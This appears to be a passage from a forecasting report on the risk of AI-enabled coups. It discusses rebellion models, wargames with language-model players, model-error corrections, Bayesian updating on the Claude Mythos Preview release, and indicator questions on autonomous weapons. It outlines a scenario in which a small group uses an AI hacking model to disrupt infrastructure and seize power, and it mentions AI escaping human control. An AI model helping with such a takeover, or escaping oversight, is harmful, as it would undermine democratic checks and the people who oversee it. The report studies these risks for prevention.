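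Loyal machines would not make revolt impossible in this model. Epstein spreads hardship and risk aversion evenly between 0 and 1. With a legitimacy of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, 80% of people would rebel if they had no chance of arrest, and 16% would rebel even if arrest were certain. But if the police never stand aside, new rebels can no longer make rebellion safer by persuading officers to give up, only by adding to the crowd.

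In Epstein's simulations, a sudden drop in legitimacy could set off a revolt when a larger but gradual decline did not. During the gradual decline, the police arrested the first rebels before others joined them. This result fits the worry that leaders who remove checks slowly will face less resistance. The model also produced long quiet periods followed by sudden outbursts, whose timing was hard to predict even though Epstein had written all the rules.

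The model is about popular revolts, so for a coup it is mainly relevant to whether the plotters could keep power afterwards. A modeller could apply the same rule to soldiers deciding whether to join a coup, which would add distance and limited information to the coordination game. But the modeller would still have to guess when officers stand aside, and that guess would largely determine the simulated effect of replacing them.

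### Language models as players

Simulated people who follow written rules are predictable, but language models can play officials who negotiate, lie and propose moves the designer had not thought of. They also make a game easy to repeat. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?*, Chretien (2026) repeated a board game about military supplies using ordinary code that AI had helped to write, but a political game has too many possible moves for that approach.

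Fable Studio's *Wargames* may be the nearest thing to a simulated coup. It used language models to re-enact the fight for control of OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned five days later. In the simulation, each leading figure tried to control the company or to end up in the best possible position. Altman returned in only 4 of 20 runs, which *Wargames* presents as a sign of how unlikely his return was.

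It could equally mean that the simulation left something out. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Altman, so the board risked keeping control of a company with almost no staff. A simulation that concentrates on the leading figures can easily underestimate that threat. Similarly, a simulated coup that left out the people who might refuse to cooperate would make the plotters look too successful.

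Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with human players more directly. They had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and gave several models the same decisions to make. The models' choices broadly matched the humans' but differed on many individual actions and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. Lamparth and colleagues described the models' simulated discussions among players as having a "farcical harmony".

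That last finding matters most for simulating coups, since a coup may depend on whether one officer in a meeting objects. If simulated officers are too agreeable, they may all join a plot or all reject it, even though real officers would have split. The models in the study were much weaker than current ones, so current models may not have these particular faults. Anyone who uses newer models should repeat the comparison with human players before trusting them.

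Researchers are still working out how to test AI players. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which human players from NATO countries faced an AI that made Russia's decisions. To make the AI realistic, the designers gave it weights for Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and its limits on escalation. If the AI then behaves cautiously, the cause could be its training or those weights. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI players to escalate.

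*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that games with language models should not inform policy or crisis response without an auditable case that they are safe for that use. A model that both plays and umpires determines what the characters try to do and whether it works, so one bias can affect the whole game. The paper also lists a failure of strategic imagination among the dangers, which would defeat the purpose of a game meant to find new routes to seizing power. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are.

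### What a count of endings can show

Suppose someone runs ten games about an automated army and three end in a takeover. If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the takeover rate would run from about 7% to 65%. Running the same game 1,000 times with AI players and getting 300 takeovers would narrow the interval to between 27% and 33%. But this is the takeover rate under the designer's rules with those players. In the earlier example, an umpire who required a 5 instead of a 4 cut the rate by more than two thirds, and running more games would only have given a more precise estimate of the new rate.

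Real games are rarely independent either. The three umpires of Intelligence Rising also designed the game, regularly exchanged lessons and wrote up the results. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and the account of the others relies largely on memory. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, so they often knew one another's ideas.

The goals that designers give players also affect how a game ends. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* compares giving each team specific win conditions with giving them none. A player who wins by staying in office as president will probably attempt more takeovers than one who has to imagine what a real president wants. Players also risk nothing if a plot fails, whereas a real general could go to prison.

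Wargames about a crisis usually start after the crisis has begun, so their results leave out the chance of it happening at all. Suppose a game starts with a president who commands an automated army and wants to stay in power illegally, and 30% of runs end in a takeover. Even if that rate were right for the real world, a 0.5% chance of reaching that situation over ten years would make the risk by this route only 0.15%.

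People who run wargames mostly accept these limits. Girven writes that the aim of RAND's games is preparedness rather than prediction. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when researchers don't yet know which factors matter or how they are related, which is certainly true of AI-enabled seizures of power. The economist Thomas Schelling made the best case for games when he pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. In a game, an opponent can think of those things, and the player has to respond. An army chief who says in a survey that officers would refuse an illegal order might find in a game that the order looks lawful, the court has not yet ruled and a rival commander has already obeyed.

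This is a good argument for using games to find possibilities, but not for treating the number of takeovers in those games as a probability. The argument also depends on who plays, so a game about coups needs some players who have served in armies and governments.

### Using games in a forecast

Forecasters can use games to estimate how many routes to a seizure of power are missing from their list. Suppose one group of designers and players finds ten routes, and a separate group finds eight, including four (40%) of the first group's ten. If the second group also found 40% of all the routes that exist, there are about 20. The two groups found 14 between them, so they missed about six. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The true number of missing routes is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the obvious ones, though some of the missing routes may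 be so improbable that they hardly matter.

Games can also help identify which assumptions matter most. An organiser could run 20 games in which military AI refuses unlawful orders and 20 in which it obeys the president, with different players but the same umpires and rules. If 4 of the first set and 12 of the second ended in a takeover, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. Both takeover rates would still depend on the rules, but the forecaster would have a reason to ask experts how likely military AI is to refuse such orders. If the gap disappeared under different umpires, the forecaster would learn that it depended on the original umpires' judgement.

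Finally, players often discover that a forecasting question is ambiguous. Suppose a game ends with two people who each claim to be president, and the company that runs the army's AI refuses to take orders from either. The players may disagree about whether anyone has seized power. A forecaster who had asked whether a small group would "control the government" would need to rewrite the question before putting it to a panel. The game also suggests asking whether, by the end of 2028, any of the listed countries will have a binding rule on whose orders military AI must follow when the presidency is in dispute. Judges could settle this nearer-term question by reading contracts and laws.

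## Combining the estimates and updating them

Treisman estimates that the United States has a 1 in 3,000 chance of democratic breakdown each year, or about 0.33% over ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's answers imply a risk of almost 9% over ten years for a large democracy. Treisman assumed that democracies will keep breaking down for the same reasons as before, while the panel assumed rapid AI progress. To combine the two figures, a forecaster has to estimate how likely each assumption is to be right.

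### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to do this for a different catastrophe. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, and physicists had written reports calling the risk negligible. Ord and his co-authors pointed out that such a report gives only the risk if its argument is sound. The full probability is

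P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

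A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. The same reasoning weakens Przeworski's estimate of 1 in 1.8 million per election. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that his method was unsuitable, and the risk in that case were 1%, the total risk would be about 1 in 95,000.

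An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. For coups, AI could invalidate the theory that plotters need many people to cooperate. A model could also fail for reasons unrelated to AI, for instance if the risk in old democracies falls more slowly with age than Przeworski's curve implies.

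Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an unknown flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate already close to zero has hardly any room to fall. The correction matters much less where the risk is high. If a possible flaw adds 0.9 percentage points, a coup-prone country's ten-year risk might go from 30% to 30.9%, while an old democracy's would go from 0.33% to about 1.2%.

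A flaw in one argument matters less if a second, independent argument reaches the same conclusion, because both would have to fail. Treisman's regression and a simple count of years without coups aren't independent, because both rely on a past in which every army consisted of people.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI causes a structural break, in any of the ways that could make past predictors unreliable, and a 5% risk of losing democracy over the decade if it does. The total is

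0.8 × 0.33% + 0.2 × 5% = 0.27% + 1% ≈ 1.3%

Nearly four fifths of this comes from the possibility of a break. The table shows how the total changes with the two judgements.

| Chance of a break | 1% risk if it happens | 5% risk if it happens | 20% risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.37% | 0.57% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 0.47% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 0.67% | 2.7% | 10% |

The highest answer in the table is 27 times the lowest, although every cell uses the same historical estimate. If that estimate were zero, the middle cell would still be 1%. Refining the regression further would therefore achieve very little. The two judgements matter about equally in the middle of the table, but the risk after a break is harder to estimate because it depends on what plotters would do in conditions none has ever faced.

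The signs of military automation and the panel's views on AI progress can help estimate the chance of a break. The coordination game gave a low estimate of the risk if a break happens, 0.24% over a decade with an automated garrison, or about 0.6% with ordinary breakdowns added. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a high estimate, almost 9%, though that includes slow declines in which AI replaces nobody. With a 20% chance of a break, the total risk would be about 0.4% using the game's estimate and 2% using the panel's.

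An expert's overall estimate already includes the chance that no break occurs, so it shouldn't be used as the risk after a break. It should be pooled with the final total, using one of the rules for combining a panel's answers. The 20% also has to be the chance of a break early enough to matter, since plotters would have only about half as long to use one that came halfway through the decade.

Applying the same numbers to a group of countries is a useful check. If a break affected 25 rich democracies and each then had an independent 5% risk, the chance of losing at least one within the decade would be 72%. A forecaster who finds 72% implausible should lower the 5%. If the 5% is kept, the group's overall risk is 21%, the weighted average of a 72% risk with a break (20% likely) and an 8% risk without one (80% likely). Treating the countries as 25 independent risks of 1.3% would give 27%, which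 is too high because a break would probably affect many of them together.

### One figure or a range

Uncertainty about an input does not by itself change the total. A forecaster who can't decide between a 10% and a 30% chance of a break can use 20% and get the same average. But the average total does change if the inputs rise and fall together. Suppose a 10% chance of a break goes with a 2% risk if it happens, and a 30% chance goes with an 8% risk, because both depend on how capable AI becomes. If the two cases are equally likely, the average total is 1.6%, while using the average inputs gives 1.3%.

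Scoring a forecast or comparing one risk with another requires a single figure. A range is more honest when the forecaster has no evidence for choosing among the inputs and the choice could change a decision. Here, the forecaster might report 1.3% and add that plausible inputs give estimates from 0.4% to 4%. Quoting the table's two extreme corners would be less informative, because each requires two unusual judgements at once.

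### Updating on new evidence

The forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a new observation should change the probability of a break. The forecaster converts the probability to odds and multiplies them by how many times more likely the observation is if a break is under way than if one is not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An observation that is twice as likely under a break doubles the odds to 0.5, a probability of 33%. In the worked example, this raises the total risk from 1.3% to 1.9%.

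If an event would raise the estimate, its absence must lower it. Suppose the chance of a break is 20%, and the event has a 40% chance of appearing if there is a break and a 20% chance if there isn't. If it fails to appear, the chance of a break falls to about 16%. People often forget this step because uneventful years get little coverage, but a forecaster who updates only on alarming news will grow more and more worried whether or not a break has occurred.

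### What Claude Mythos Preview implied

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic cited the large increase in capabilities as its reason for not making the model generally available, and gave it to selected partners for defensive work through Project Glasswing. A forum post the following month, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, argues that such models make some coups more plausible because fewer people are needed to cause serious disruption. In the post's scenario, a small group gets early access, finds weaknesses in important infrastructure and times its attack for a constitutional crisis. The group then uses its existing political or security contacts to claim authority while institutions struggle to respond.

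Another concern in the post is that private companies now decide who may have these capabilities and who gets help defending against them. But the post doesn't address how much more likely the restricted release was if the feared mechanism is real. AI was already getting better at hacking, and a company worried about ordinary criminals would have had the same reason to restrict the model. The release would have been quite likely even if armies keep their crews and officers keep refusing illegal orders. If its probability was 60% under a break and 50% otherwise, the odds of a break should rise by a factor of 1.2. That raises the probability of a break from 20% to 23%, and the total risk from about 1.3% to 1.4%.

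A much larger update needs a much larger ratio. *The coup that arrived early*, an essay on LessWrong, says that with Mythos and Glasswing, Forethought's warning "became the present". To raise the chance of a break from 20% to 90%, the release would have to be 36 times as likely with a break as without one, so it could have had at most about a 3% chance of happening without a break. That is hard to believe, because *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

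Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that by 13 May the institute had found OpenAI's model comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could use OpenAI's model. If rivals catch up this quickly, one company will struggle to keep a decisive advantage to itself long enough to seize power with it. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that a company could keep such a lead. Suppose they also thought a rival had a 30% chance of matching the company's model within five weeks if the company could keep its lead, and a 60% chance if it couldn't. After seeing a rival do so, the forecaster should lower the 20% to 11%. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an English-speaking intelligence alliance, no longer believe anyone can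 confine such capabilities to well-meaning users.

This doesn't refute the post, which predicted that rivals would soon catch up and that small groups would then find disruption easier. But easier disruption does not give a group contacts in the army and the civil service. One commenter, a self-described hacker, pointed out that motivated people can already break into important systems with ordinary tools, and that the break-in is rarely the decisive step. The commenter also argued, based on Singh's theory, that a uniquely powerful model could help plotters as a radio station once did, and therefore wanted the model released widely.

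There are two more reasons for a small update. First, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* mentions critics who suspected that Anthropic restricted the model because the company was short of computing power. If they were right, the restriction is not evidence of danger. Second, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, treat the same release as a warning about AI that escapes human control, and an event that fits several different fears is usually weak evidence for any one of them.

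### Questions that will be settled soon

Better evidence would come from events that are much more likely if the cooperation requirement is falling. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts which near-term questions would be the best indicators of catastrophic risk, according to Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, a prediction-market question taken from that research.

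Several American decisions about who commands autonomous weapons have deadlines. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new command of this type, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no law. Whether the command starts work under a statute or by delegation matters more than whether it meets its deadline. The military has ordinary reasons to bring its drones together, and a single headquarters doesn't by itself remove the officers who could refuse an order.

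Other questions concern independent checks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to allow human intervention, have fail-safe manual control and record how they select targets. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses. It relies on the Pentagon's testing office, which had already lost most of its staff and whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two thirds. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

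International rules will take longer. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in November, countries agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks run by consensus, so one country can block a deal.

The table gives invented probabilities for four such questions and shows how each answer would change a 20% chance of a break.

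| Question | Yes, under a break | Yes, otherwise | Chance of a break after yes | After no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the new command start work by October 2027 without a statute? | 30% | 15% | 33% | 17% |
| Can one operator command fifty armed vehicles by the end of 2028? | 50% | 15% | 45% | 13% |
| Does US law require fail-safe manual control by the end of 2027? | 50% | 65% | 16% | 26% |
| Do states adopt a binding treaty by the end of 2028? | 4% | 6% | 14% | 20% |

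The operator question is the most useful because its two probabilities differ the most. The treaty question is nearly useless because the answer will almost certainly be no in either case. All four questions need careful wording. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people do not even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Scoring the answers

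The Brier score, or squared error, can show who understood the situation better. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a break is coming and gives the probabilities in the table's second column, while a sceptic gives those in the third. If only the law on manual control passes, the first forecaster's average score is

(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.04²) / 4 ≈ 0.15

The sceptic's score is 0.04, which is better. The scores are 0.25 and 0.47 if the command starts without a statute, one operator can command fifty vehicles, and neither the law nor the treaty arrives. Forecasting 50% every time would also score 0.25.

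The same results can update the chance of a break. Applying the four ratios lowers it from 20% to 9% in the first case and raises it to 71% in the second. Both changes are too large, because the calculation treats the answers as independent. One defence secretary could push through the new command, loosen the rules on operators and lobby against the law, so the four answers may provide little more evidence than one. Four questions are also far too few to separate skill from luck, so organisers would want several dozen, covering more than one country.

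### Acting on an uncertain estimate

A low probability can still justify precautions if the harm would be large enough, as Ord and colleagues showed for the collider. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so someone willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths could tolerate a risk of only about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they did not think anyone had shown that it was.

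Suppose a seizure of power would do $10 trillion of harm. A $1 billion programme of manual controls and incident reporting that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth its cost if the ten-year risk was above 0.1%. Every figure in the table of combined estimates is above that, so sceptics and worriers could both support the programme. A $100 billion programme, perhaps to keep human crews on most weapons, might cut the risk by half. It would be a better choice than the cheaper one only if the risk was above about 2.5%, which is true in three of the table's nine cells, so people who disagree about AI would have good reason to disagree about the larger programme.

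Analysts call uncertainty deep when people cannot agree on which model or probabilities to use. One response is to choose the option with the smallest possible regret, meaning how much worse it turns out than the best option would have. The table gives each programme's cost plus the expected harm that remains, in billions of dollars.

| | Cost if the risk is 0.4% | Cost if the risk is 10% | Largest regret |
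|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 40 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cheap programme | 37 | 901 | 301 |
| Expensive programme | 120 | 600 | 83 |

This rule favours the expensive programme, while a forecaster who accepted 1.3% would choose the cheap one. Forecasters can apply the rule without estimating how likely the 10% case is, but this is also a weakness, because anyone can justify the expensive programme by adding a more frightening case.

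Precautions can also create the danger they are meant to prevent. Nationalising an AI company would make a seizure of power by its head less likely, but it would give a president control of the same systems. Ord and colleagues faced the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, because doing so might conceivably end the world. They replied that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. Nationalisation has plausible mechanisms for both raising and lowering the risk, so a forecaster has to estimate both effects rather than assume they cancel. Measures that limit everyone, such as requiring military AI to obey the law, are easier to defend.

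A common objection to this exercise is that a decimal point makes a guess seem more authoritative. The 20% and the 5% have no data behind them, and someone who reads "1.3%" in a briefing may not know that. The objection applies equally to reassuring numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure excludes the far greater chance that the analysis contains a mistake.

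Even without a published number, a government that does nothing is guessing, because it acts as if the risk were low. But the critics are right that 1.3% on its own would mislead. A forecaster should publish the inputs with it and state which ones have supporting evidence. A reader who thinks the chance of a break is 2% instead of 20% can then change that input and get 0.43%.
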